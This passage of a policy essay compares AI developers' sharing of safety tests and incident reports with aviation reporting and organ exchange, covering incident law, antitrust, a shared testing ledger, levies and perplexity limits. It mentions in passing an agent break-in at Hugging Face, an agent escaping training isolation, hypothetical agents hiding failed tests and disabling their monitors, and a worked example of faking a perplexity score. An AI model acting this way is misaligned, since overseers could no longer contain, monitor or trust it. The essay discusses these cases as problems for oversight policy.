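Aviation rewards reports differently. In December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain on its approach to Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mistake on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration, the American aviation regulator, set up a confidential reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were wary of reporting mistakes to the agency that could punish them, so NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports in 1976. Its analysts can contact the person who filed a report, but they remove identifying details before adding the report to a public database. They also send alerts about urgent hazards to those who can fix them.

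The FAA does not use these reports to punish the people who file them, except when they involve accidents or crimes. If it learns of a violation in another way, it can still record the violation. But it will normally waive the fine or licence suspension if the pilot filed a report within ten days, did not act deliberately, and had no violation in the previous five years.

This reward does not grow with the number of reports, so a pilot gains nothing extra by filing several about one mistake, but loses the protection by hiding it. The programme has received more than two million reports. NASA warns against using them to measure how often a problem occurs, because nobody knows how many incidents go unreported. Airlines do not keep a balance of reports with each other. Separate rules require them to report accidents.

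An AI version would need a body separate from the regulator to receive reports, and a regulator willing to reduce penalties for prompt reporting. It would also need to protect individual engineers, since a company and its employees may disagree about what to disclose. The dispute over the dismissals at OpenAI shows why this could matter. Lighter penalties would not stop customers from leaving a company after a serious incident became public.

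### What the law requires in December 2026

Laws in the European Union and California already require AI developers to report serious incidents to governments, not to each other. New York's reporting requirements begin in January 2027.

| | European Union | California | New York |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Law | AI Act, with deadlines in its code of practice | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
| Start | August 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
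| Main incidents | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; violations of fundamental rights; serious cybersecurity breaches; serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Harm from a catastrophic risk; death or injury from stolen or altered model weights or from loss of control; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | Much the same as in California |
| Recipient | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | California's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services |
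| Deadline | 2 to 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |

The European duty covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones. The AI Act requires providers to report "without undue delay", and the code of practice sets specific deadlines. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, providers have two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for the other types. They must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

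The first report covers what happened, whom it harmed, which model was involved and what the provider is doing about it. The final report adds an analysis of the causes and any related patterns, including near misses. Filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Companies that sign the code must also look for incidents in news reports, research papers and incident databases, according to Future of Life Institute (2025). The code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it in 2025, but the duty in the AI Act still binds Meta.

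The EU's July 2026 amendment left this duty unchanged but postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring. Providers of these systems will have to report serious incidents to national authorities. *Digital Omnibus on AI* gives the new dates as December 2027 for most high-risk systems and August 2028 for those that are safety components of regulated products. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the amendment also expanded the AI Office's enforcement role.

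The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents shows how the definitions differ. Under the European rules, it would probably count as a serious cybersecurity breach, with a five-day reporting deadline. There is no sign that the break-in injured anyone, so California's law would probably apply only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls. The deception would also have to show a materially higher risk of catastrophe and have happened outside a test designed to provoke it.

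The penalties differ too. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic spends $1.25 billion a month on rented computing power, or about $1 million every 35 minutes. The AI Office can add daily penalties of up to 5 percent of a company's average daily turnover for as long as a breach continues.

None of these laws entitles other developers to see the reports. California exempts the reports from public-records requests and will publish only an anonymized, aggregated summary each year, starting in 2027. The summary may show trends, but it will come too late to warn a competitor about a flaw criminals are already exploiting. A developer could therefore comply fully with the law and still fail to warn its competitors, as United did in 1974.

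### A minimum, a balance or a duty?

For severe incidents, a legal duty is the best of the three because it doesn't have to pay a developer for causing harm. It still works only if hiding an incident is worse for the developer than reporting it. In the example of A and B, reporting the severe incident loses B 30. Suppose B would be caught hiding it one time in five and would then suffer the same loss plus a fine. The fine would have to exceed 120 to make reporting the better choice:

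```
0.2 x (30 + 120) = 30
```

If inspections raised the chance of discovery to one in two, any fine above 30 would be enough. Better detection can therefore largely substitute for a larger fine.

A minimum contribution suits routine technical warnings, such as new ways to get around a model's safeguards. These warnings resemble the attack data that security companies share, and recipients can check them by trying the techniques on their own models. Each technique would have to count only once toward the minimum, since software can easily generate thousands of variations. The minimum should also depend on a developer's size, because a small company will discover fewer attacks than one with hundreds of millions of users.

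The case for a balance is weakest for incident reports. A developer with few incidents would owe reports to the others, even if it had few because its models were safe. It could meet that obligation only by finding more failures, inventing some or waiting for its models to cause them. A minimum for incident reports would create the same pressure, so any minimum should apply only to warnings about outside attacks. The Frontier Model Forum's voluntary agreement could include such a minimum. Severe incidents would still be subject to the law, whether or not competitors had reported any of their own.

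## Which conditions of organ exchange are missing among competing AI developers?

Several conditions favour organ exchange among Eurotransplant's members. All of them face emergencies, their own patients benefit from the exchange, and they do not compete with each other through transplants. Organs are also hard to hide, and the members' laws allow the exchange. Competing AI developers lack most of these conditions, and rules could create only some of the missing ones.

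### Do developers need each other's help?

A patient in any of the eight countries can suddenly develop liver failure, so each country has a reason to join the pool before it needs help. Small countries can contribute too. Slovenia has fewer donors than Germany but also fewer emergencies, and a liver from a Slovenian donor is as useful to a German patient as one from a German donor.

A large developer can run its safety tests on a small fraction of its own chips, while a small developer may have none to spare. The large developer would therefore lend computing power often and almost never borrow it. In the favour game, a party that gives often and almost never receives stops helping. Countries also cannot buy livers, whereas developers of either size could rent chips or hire an outside evaluator.

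The developer with the strongest model usually meets new kinds of failure first, so it would supply most of the findings about new dangers and may learn little from the others' results. Skill in designing tests is more evenly spread, as the 2025 swap between OpenAI and Anthropic suggests.

The leading developer can also change. In August 2026 Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two American antitrust agencies, pointed to near-weekly model releases as a sign of healthy competition, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). If developers could not predict who would lead next year, their position would be much like that of countries that cannot predict their emergencies. But a developer that expects to stay ahead has little reason to join an exchange, and its findings are the ones the others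 need most.

Developers need each other more when defending against outside attacks. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* describes how Chinese laboratories have used deceptive methods to collect answers from American models and train their own models on them, a practice known as distillation. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed information about such campaigns in 2026, and any developer with a good model could be the next target. Chris Meserole, who heads the Frontier Model Forum, testified that the information needed to counter the campaigns is spread across many companies. One company might recognise the accounts an attacker uses, and another the network they come from.

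The comparison with insurance is imperfect because insurance works best when members have emergencies at different times. Suppose each of five developers has a 5 percent chance of an emergency in any week. If the emergencies are independent, all five have one in the same week about once every 3.2 million weeks. If every emergency comes from a trick that works on all their models, this happens about once every 20 weeks, and no developer has staff or chips to lend the others.

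Warnings don't run out in this way, and they help most when a threat affects everyone. The insurance argument therefore supports sharing warnings about attacks much better than it supports lending computing power.

### How two developers can be in balance and test too little

When a country repays a liver, a patient in the creditor country benefits, but much of the benefit of a safety test goes to people outside the companies involved. Hugging Face, for example, had no say in how carefully OpenAI tested the agents that broke into its servers.

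Suppose developers A and B test each other's models in blocks of 100 hours. Each developer provides one block for every block it receives, at a cost of 8 per block. Each block a developer receives prevents less harm than the one before. Without the testing, the model's developer would bear 20 percent of the harm prevented, and the public would bear the rest.

| Block | Harm prevented per model | Developer's share | Cost to each developer | Worthwhile for the developers? | Worthwhile for everyone together? |
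| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50 | 10 | 8 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 30 | 6 | 8 | No | Yes |
| 3 | 20 | 4 | 8 | No | Yes |
| 4 | 12 | 2.4 | 8 | No | Yes |
| 5 | 6 | 1.2 | 8 | No | No |

A and B stop after one block each. Neither owes the other anything, so a ledger would balance, as it would if each had done all four blocks or none. For each model, three more blocks would prevent harm worth 62 at a cost of 24, so the two developers together forgo a net benefit of 76.

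Organ accounts have this weakness too, since two countries that found no donors at all would also be in balance. But the patients who died waiting would be those countries' own citizens, who can press their governments to find more donors. People harmed by an AI model may live in a different country from its developer and have no dealings with the company.

Lawsuits, fines or lost customers can make developers bear more of the harm. In the example, a developer would agree to the second block if it bore at least 27 percent of the harm, to the third at 40 percent, and to the fourth at 67 percent. Liability could therefore correct much of the problem, although a company can't pay for a catastrophe that costs more than everything it owns. The ledger can't make this correction because it can only divide a given amount of testing fairly.

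### What delay and disclosure do to a competitor

An AI developer that delays a model for testing may lose customers to a competitor that doesn't, whereas a German hospital loses none when a Belgian patient receives a transplant.

Suppose A and B are about to release similar models. Another 60 days of testing would save each of them 5 by preventing failures. If both wait, each also loses 2 because some customers put off buying. If only one waits, it loses 20 to the other.

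| | A's result | B's result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both release now | 0 | 0 |
| Both wait | +3 | +3 |
| Only A waits | −15 | +20 |
| Only B waits | +20 | −15 |

Both developers would rather wait together than release together, but each does better by releasing now, whatever the other does. The same problem can arise when developers give a government access before release. A recent American executive order calls for a voluntary 30-day review of new models. Just Security suggests that several companies might want to allow more time but fear falling behind competitors if they do so alone.

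A debt could in principle help. If A waited alone this time and B repaid the debt by waiting alone next time, each would gain 5 over the two releases, almost as much as the 6 they would gain by waiting together twice. But B would have to lose 15 when its turn came, and would be tempted to default if its next model was especially important. Taking turns to release products also comes close to dividing up a market, which competition law forbids.

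Disclosure hurts a leading developer more when its lead is short. Meserole testified that American models used to be 12 to 18 months ahead of foreign ones and that distillation had helped cut this to between four and six months. Information that saves a follower one month shortens an 18-month lead by about 6 percent and a four-month lead by a quarter.

Rivalry can also make companies more careful. The EU's antitrust chief says competition in AI reduces risk, according to the Law360 headline *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on developers to let outside teams check their safety work from inside their offices. Sam Altman promised within a day that OpenAI would do so, according to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026).

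This kind of competition works best for promises that everyone can see. Few customers could judge how much it mattered that OpenAI's first agreements with evaluators fell short of Anthropic's.

### Why a model is easier to hide than a liver

Once a hospital reports a donor, Eurotransplant controls the allocation. To keep a liver off the match list, doctors would have to find a suitable patient and operate within hours, with many colleagues watching. They would gain one transplant, often for a patient who could have received the liver anyway.

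A developer can keep a finished model secret for months while using it to write code and help build the next model, whereas a stored liver only deteriorates. No neutral body automatically learns that the model exists. Under the American executive order, the review takes place before release, so it wouldn't cover a model that the developer only uses internally. It would also come too late for failures during development, such as the Hugging Face break-in.

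Hospitals can also fail to report donors, but they don't gain a secret supply of organs by doing so.

A long period of secrecy does give inspectors more chances. Suppose a developer hides a model for six months, and outside inspectors have a 10 percent chance of discovering it each month. They will find it in time with a probability of:

```
1 - 0.9^6 = 47 percent
```

If they have a 25 percent chance each month, the probability rises to 82 percent. An inspector looking for a hidden liver would have to arrive within hours. Evaluators based inside a company could therefore make concealment much riskier, if they can see which models are running and employees feel free to talk to them. Developers now grant this access voluntarily and decide how far it goes.

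### What competition law allows

Competition law, called antitrust law in the United States, limits what rivals may agree on. American courts treat some agreements, such as price-fixing, as illegal in themselves. They judge others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. Swapping test results would probably fall under this more lenient standard. An agreement to hold back models is riskier, because a court could treat it as a restriction on output, and so as illegal in itself.

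Public safety is a weak defence even under the rule of reason. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), an antitrust specialist cites the Supreme Court's 1978 decision in the National Society of Professional Engineers case. The society had banned competitive bidding on the grounds that it would lead to unsafe work, and the Court rejected this defence.

The agencies have offered little guidance. In late 2024 the FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their general guidelines from 2000 on collaboration between competitors. Companies can still ask for an opinion on a specific plan, but the answer often takes months. Just Security argues that this uncertainty leads company lawyers to block useful cooperation. Meserole testified that the Forum's members had to be cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it.

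This testimony is the best evidence that the law already affects the sharing of warnings. But companies reluctant to help competitors also have a reason to blame the law. The Just Security article develops an earlier proposal for an exemption and acknowledges that competitive pressure and personal rivalries may also limit cooperation.

### The proposed American exemption

In July 2026, a Democrat and a Republican from each chamber of Congress introduced a bill to remove some of this uncertainty. The Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026) presents it mainly as a defence against distillation and other threats to national security. The bill's text, the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), goes further and would let companies exchange information and assistance to deal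 with risks such as weapons development, disruption of critical infrastructure and loss of human control over AI.

"Assistance" includes software, hardware, data and staff, so the exemption could cover much of what a testing ledger would record. Several of its conditions would still affect the design:

- Tests unrelated to the listed risks would get no protection. The tests for invented facts in the 2025 swap would probably fall outside.
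- The exemption does not allow companies to exchange price or cost information. If developers settled debts of computing power in money, they would be safer using a public price index than their own costs.
- It does not allow boycotts either. Excluding a member for failing to pay its debts could lead to a dispute over whether the others were enforcing a rule or shutting out a competitor.
- No more than an "insubstantial part" of the cooperation may serve other purposes. A company that receives information or assistance must also have internal controls to limit other uses.

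The bill would also let companies agree to delay a model if they first notified the Justice Department in writing, naming the risk and the scope of the restriction. The department could still ask a court to stop them if the agreement was likely to increase the risks overall. If sued, the companies would have to prove they had acted in good faith. An earlier version, in a June amendment published by the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), put the same burden of proof on them.

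The exemption has not become law. AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026) lists no action on the Senate bill after its introduction. Senators had also secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year, according to Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026).

Cybersecurity is an encouraging precedent. In April 2014 the two antitrust agencies stated that antitrust law should not stop companies from sharing information about cyberattacks. Congress added a statutory exemption only 20 months later, in December 2015, which mattered because the agencies' statement could not prevent private lawsuits or claims under state law.

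### Testing together and slowing down together

The AI exemption faces more resistance, largely because companies have asked for permission to slow down together. Amodei requested a narrow waiver in September 2026 so that competitors could discuss safety. Later that month, AI users in Florida and California sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google, accusing them of illegally restraining competition by publicly agreeing to slow development (Law360, *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*). The plaintiffs allege harm to paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

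Some officials are suspicious too. Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for more safety regulation while also seeking an exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the Trump administration called the companies' request for a broad exemption "moat-digging", an attempt to keep out new competitors. Another senior American official was more open, saying that enforcers needed to hear more about possible collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem.

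These objections are much weaker against shared testing, because a developer that tests a competitor's model doesn't have to agree to delay its own model or raise its price. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, by Miller, a lawyer at V&E, argues that existing legal routes leave companies more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 without an antitrust exemption, and the Frontier Model Forum's members have agreed to share warnings.

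Most of the specialists in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce collection also oppose an exemption, although many would welcome guidance. One suggests a standard-setting organisation, while another warns that industries have often used safety as a pretext for standards that harm competition. Prompt guidance on specific activities may be enough for a testing agreement, but joint delays would probably need legislation.

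European authorities cannot grant a comparable waiver. The EU stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004, so companies have to judge for themselves whether an agreement is legal. Constantin notes that the EU has since created only one informal safe harbour for standards between competitors, and it covers sustainability. An American exemption would not protect developers from European enforcement, so a worldwide testing agreement would need to satisfy both systems.

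### Which differences could rules repair?

The table ranks the differences from the easiest to repair to the hardest.

| Difference | What rules could do | What would remain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Competition law | Permit specific kinds of testing and warnings | Disputes over joint delays and exclusion |
| Benefits to outsiders | Require a minimum amount of testing or make developers pay for more of the harm | Uncertainty about how much testing is enough |
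| Concealment | Give inspectors access during development and protect employees who talk to them | Models and records that inspectors miss |
| One-sided needs | Scale contributions to size and limit exchange to resources that every member needs | Leaders with little to gain |
| Rivalry | Impose the same delay on everyone and keep test results away from competitors | A reason to exploit whatever a competitor reveals |

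Competition law comes first because legislators created that obstacle and can change it without changing how developers behave. A minimum testing requirement is also easy to write, but inspectors can enforce it only if they know which models exist, so enforcement depends partly on preventing developers from concealing models.

One-sided need is harder to fix because no rule can make a leading developer need help from one that is behind. A government could force the leader to contribute, but that would be closer to a tax than to mutual insurance. Rivalry is the hardest to fix because it lasts as long as the companies sell competing models. Making them all delay their releases removes the advantage of releasing first, but only if the delay binds every serious competitor, including those abroad.

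## What would a workable agreement contain, and would a levy or a legal duty do better?

The rules below are an illustration, and nobody has proposed them in this form. They cover only evaluation access, because developers can pay money for computing power they owe, and the law can better handle reports of severe incidents. One outside evaluator runs all the tests. A member can ask it a question about another member's model. The evaluator tests the model and reports the answer, but doesn't let the member see the model.

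The unit of account is the access-day, a working day on which a developer gives the evaluator access to its strongest model, even if it uses that model only internally, and supplies the computing power for the tests.

1. Every member gives a minimum number of access-days a year for tests that the evaluator chooses. No credit reduces this minimum, since two developers could otherwise keep their accounts balanced while testing very little.
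2. A running balance records only the days above the minimum that members give at each other's request. When the evaluator is short of staff, it serves the member with the highest balance first, which rewards generosity without making anyone indebted to a particular rival.
3. Only an urgent test creates a debt in kind, because a developer that interrupts its own work at short notice needs a firmer promise than a better place in the queue.
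4. Each access class has its own accounts, because ordinary questions cannot replace an inspection of a model's internals.
5. No member may owe more than 20 access-days in any class, so the others lose little if it closes down. A member at the cap can still request urgent tests, but it pays for them in money.
6. Credits and claims expire after 12 months, so nobody can save them for a competitor's most important release. The clock stops while a debtor refuses to pay, since it could otherwise wait until the debt expired.
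7. A neutral record-keeper keeps the accounts, decides which requests are urgent and can inspect each member's computing records, because a developer could otherwise hide its strongest model.

A member that refuses an urgent request cannot make requests of its own until it grants access, and the record-keeper publishes the refusal. The record-keeper should be separate from the evaluator, because the evaluator gets more work whenever a request is approved.

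### A year with three developers

Suppose the minimum is 20 access-days plus one for every full $1 billion a developer spends on computing power each year. Under the European code of practice, 20 working days is also the minimum appropriate for most evaluations.

| Developer | Yearly spending on computing power | Minimum access-days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | $40 billion | 20 + 40 = 60 |
| B | $10 billion | 20 + 10 = 30 |
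| C | $0.5 billion | 20 + 0 = 20 |

All three meet their minimum. The next table shows what they do beyond it, all in access class AL2. Every balance starts at zero.

| Month | What happens | A's balance | B's balance | C's balance | Debt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March | 15-day test of A's model for B | +15 | −15 | 0 | None |
| May | 5-day test of B's model for C | +15 | −10 | −5 | None |
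| June | 4-day test of A's model for C | +19 | −10 | −9 | None |
| July | Urgent 8-day test of A's model for C | +19 | −10 | −9 | C owes A 8 days |
| September | 3-day test of C's model for A, as part repayment | +19 | −10 | −9 | C owes A 5 days |
| November | A refuses B an urgent 10-day test | +19 | −10 | −9 | C owes A 5 days |

In June, B also wanted a test of A's model, but the evaluator had staff for only one test. C went first because its balance of −5 was higher than B's −10.

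In July, C discovers that its coding agent has been hiding failed tests from users. C cannot tell whether the cause is its own training or a technique that other developers also use. The record-keeper approves C's urgent request, and the evaluator finds the same behaviour in A's model, so A also benefits from the test. C's debt of eight days is well below the cap.

If credits could reduce the minimum, A could use its +19 to cut its required access next year from 60 days to 41, although its models would need as much testing as before. The following March, the 15-day test expires, so A's balance drops to +4 and B's rises to +5, while C's stays at −9.

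In November, one of B's agents disables the software that monitors it. A has trained its newest model in a similar way, so B requests an urgent test. The test would delay the model's release by two weeks, which would cost A $200 million, so A refuses.

The record-keeper publishes the refusal and suspends A's requests, including its remaining claim on C. This hardly hurts A, which used only three days of access to other members' models all year. A suspension would hurt B and C much more, since they used 15 and 17 days.

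Expelling A would mainly punish the others, because A gave 87 of the year's 145 access-days (60 + 15 + 4 + 8, including the minimum), or 60 percent. Members could instead pay a deposit that they forfeit if they refuse an urgent request. To deter A from refusing in November, its deposit would have to exceed $200 million, which is 0.5 percent of its yearly spending on computing power. A would probably rather stay out than risk that much for a group it barely needs. The agreement therefore has the least influence over the developer whose models matter most to the others.

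### Buying tests or funding them with a levy

Developers could also do without a ledger. The table compares three alternatives, using the same three developers.

| | Ordinary purchase | Levy that pays outside evaluators | Legal duty to admit evaluators |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cost | Whatever each developer chooses to spend | $50.5 million a year at 0.1 percent of spending on computing power | Hosting by developers, plus the evaluators' pay |
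| Resistance to gaming | Weak, because the developer picks its tester | Strong for payment, but a levy gives no access | Strong if evaluators can find every model |
| Small developers | Pay the market price | Pay in proportion to size | Bear a heavier burden unless the law scales the duty |
| Enforceability | Only what the contract covers | Much like a tax | Fines or a blocked release |

Buying tests is the simplest option. Developers already hire outside testers, and a small company can buy one test without joining an agreement. But a tester that wants another contract has a reason to please its client.

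A two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how serious this problem can be. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues found that these auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had some of their readings checked. Auditors under this system were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories they audited polluted less.

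The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much the central pool contributed. Measuring a chimney's emissions is also easier than judging whether a model might deceive people. Still, the experiment is good evidence against letting developers choose and pay their own testers.

A levy could fund such a pool. At 0.1 percent of spending on computing power, A would pay $40 million, B $10 million and C $0.5 million. If each tester costs $500,000 a year, including equipment, the total would pay for 101 testers. Developers might understate their spending, for example by leaving out rented chips, but auditors could check their figures against invoices.

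British gambling companies show why the rate should be compulsory. They used to choose how much to give for research, prevention and treatment of gambling harm, and the British government said some gave as little as £1 a year. In April 2025 it replaced these contributions with a levy on what companies keep after paying winners, set at 0.1 to 1.1 percent depending on the type of gambling.

American drug companies have helped pay for the review of their medicines since a 1992 law introduced fees. In the 2025 fiscal year, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) charged $4.3 million for an application with clinical data, though a small business could have the fee waived for its first application. The FDA negotiates its performance goals with the industry every five years, which gives companies some influence over the agency that judges them. A fee on each release would also suit AI poorly, because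 a developer would pay nothing for a model it used only internally.

Funding alone does not give an evaluator access to a company. With $50.5 million but no right of entry, it could test only the models that any customer can use.

### A legal duty to admit evaluators

The European Union's AI Act already gives the AI Office a limited right to examine companies' general-purpose models. The Office may test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, and it can demand access to the source code. It can use these powers when a company's documents are not enough to judge whether the company complies with the law, or to investigate serious risks. The Act does not provide for evaluators who stay inside a company.

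*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that would require such evaluators. The legislation's five principles are risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of progress.

*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes how government agencies, or organisations they license, would test every frontier model for risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Evaluators would have roughly the same access as employees. The government could block a model's release, or even its training, if the risk to the public was unacceptable.

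The power to block a release would matter in a case like A's refusal. Suppose A has a turnover of $50 billion a year. European daily penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover would cost it at most:

```
$50 billion / 365 x 0.05 x 14 days = $96 million
```

That is less than half of the $200 million A saves by refusing. The AI Act also allows fines of up to 3 percent of yearly turnover, or $1.5 billion for A, which would be enough to deter A if it expected to pay. But a fine can come years later, after long litigation. If the government could hold back the model until A admitted the evaluator, A would save nothing by refusing.

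Amodei's main argument for a law is that companies cannot regulate themselves, because "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public. Such a law would take over the minimum and the inspections from the illustrative agreement, leaving a ledger to cover only the extra tests that developers request from each other.

The law would still leave room for such an agreement. Amodei wants federal rules mainly to set a minimum that states may exceed, and wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they follow the rules. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with both points. Liability would also give developers a reason to test more than the minimum.

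David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry controls the rules that are supposed to restrain it, Axios reported in December 2026. Sacks had already criticised a safety bill drafted by Anthropic. The bill would cover any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, and Sacks warned that this would eventually include much smaller startups, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

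A rough estimate supports Sacks on the threshold. An H100 chip can do about 990 trillion calculations a second. If training uses 40 percent of that capacity, 10²⁵ calculations take about 7 million chip-hours. At the October 2026 price of $2.74 an hour, that would cost about $19 million, which a well-funded startup could afford. A threshold based on a company's total spending would better spare small developers.

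The charge of regulatory capture applies even more to a private ledger than to a law, because the largest developers would write the ledger's rules and could set a minimum that newcomers could not meet. In the illustration, C gives 40 access-days per $1 billion it spends on computing power, while A gives 1.5. A law at least goes through a legislature where small companies and the public can object.

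Sacks himself suggested that companies act without waiting for others. Saunders (2026), in *AIPolitics 29*, quotes a September reply to Amodei telling the leading companies to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". Anthropic has since taken some steps alone. It now waits 14 days after training a model before using it for research on making future models more capable, and it has postponed training its next model from November to January. But these steps do not oblige any competitor to do the same.

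The Trump administration's main alternative to legislation is a voluntary accord. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that six companies agreed in September to internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up part of the accord as "police yourselves". Amodei is more positive and says the accord advocates steps similar to embedded evaluation across the industry. The audits could be useful for a ledger if a neutral record-keeper could compare their results, but a company that oversees itself has little reason to reveal that it gave less than its rivals.

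A federal law is uncertain. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Newsweek that the administration would veto AI regulation. Until that changes, new legal duties are more likely to come from states and Europe.

### Agreed limits on capability

OpenAI has proposed a different approach from shared testing. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal does not specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke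 the rules.

In the newsletter commentary *AI*, Parekh (2026) considers enforcement the main difference between the two plans. Amodei also favours capability thresholds, but wants a qualified agency to apply them and be able to stop a training run.

A ledger could record whether each developer had stayed within the limits, but it should not let anyone earn credits towards exceeding them. If B stayed far below a limit and transferred its unused allowance to A, the average would still look safe, but a single model that people could not control would be dangerous however weak B's model was.

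Credits for pauses would be just as risky. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from an isolated training environment, and the company says the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage. With credits for pauses, OpenAI would have earned credit for dealing with its own failure. Anthropic says no incident prompted its postponement, but a record-keeper would need access to internal records to confirm such a claim.

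### Why the proposed yardstick is easy to game

OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. Before each token, or word fragment, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The calculation uses the probability it gave to the one that actually followed:

```
loss       = average of -ln(probability of the correct token)
perplexity = e^loss
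```

A model that gave every correct token a probability of 10 percent would have a perplexity of 10. Lower perplexity is better. Developers usually measure it after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text, and before reinforcement learning.

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's scores going back to GPT-3.5. He acknowledged that this gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Less than two weeks later, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published his company's scores in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and described this as responding in kind. The two companies exchanged sensitive information without a ledger, although Anthropic could have read OpenAI's scores and kept its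 own secret.

Kaplan welcomes the idea of shared measures but sees three problems with using this one as a limit. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the article, lists them.

Loss doesn't reflect what models learn after pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of general capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137, against 149 for o3. A minimum allowed loss could therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.

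Developers could also easily worsen a model's perplexity score without making the model less capable. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) suggests that a model could be extremely capable without using the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly wherever a Z appeared.

Suppose developers have agreed not to train a model with a loss below 2.05, and one of them has a model with a loss of 2.00. It deliberately trains the model to predict one token in a hundred very badly, with a loss of 12 on those tokens:

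```
0.99 x 2.00 + 0.01 x 12 = 2.10
```

The model now appears to comply, although it predicts the other 99 percent of tokens as well as before. Testers with AL2 access might notice the trick by retraining the model briefly and checking whether its score suddenly improved. With only AL1 access, they could not calculate the loss, because they could not see the model's probabilities.

Kaplan's remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which may be more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

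Larsen and colleagues still think perplexity limits would do some good and would be harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety argument. But a ledger should not base each member's contribution on perplexity. If better scores meant more required access-days, developers could reduce their contributions by deliberately worsening their scores.

The illustration uses spending on computing power, which is easier to audit. But if A found a way to train equally capable models for half the money, its minimum would fall from 60 access-days to 40, although its models would be no safer.

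OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* had already called for common measurements in September. Kaplan recommends tracking, alongside loss, a model's capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. A developer would find it harder to distort all of these at once. But evaluators need internal records to measure the effect on research, and they may not be free to publish them, as METR found at Anthropic.
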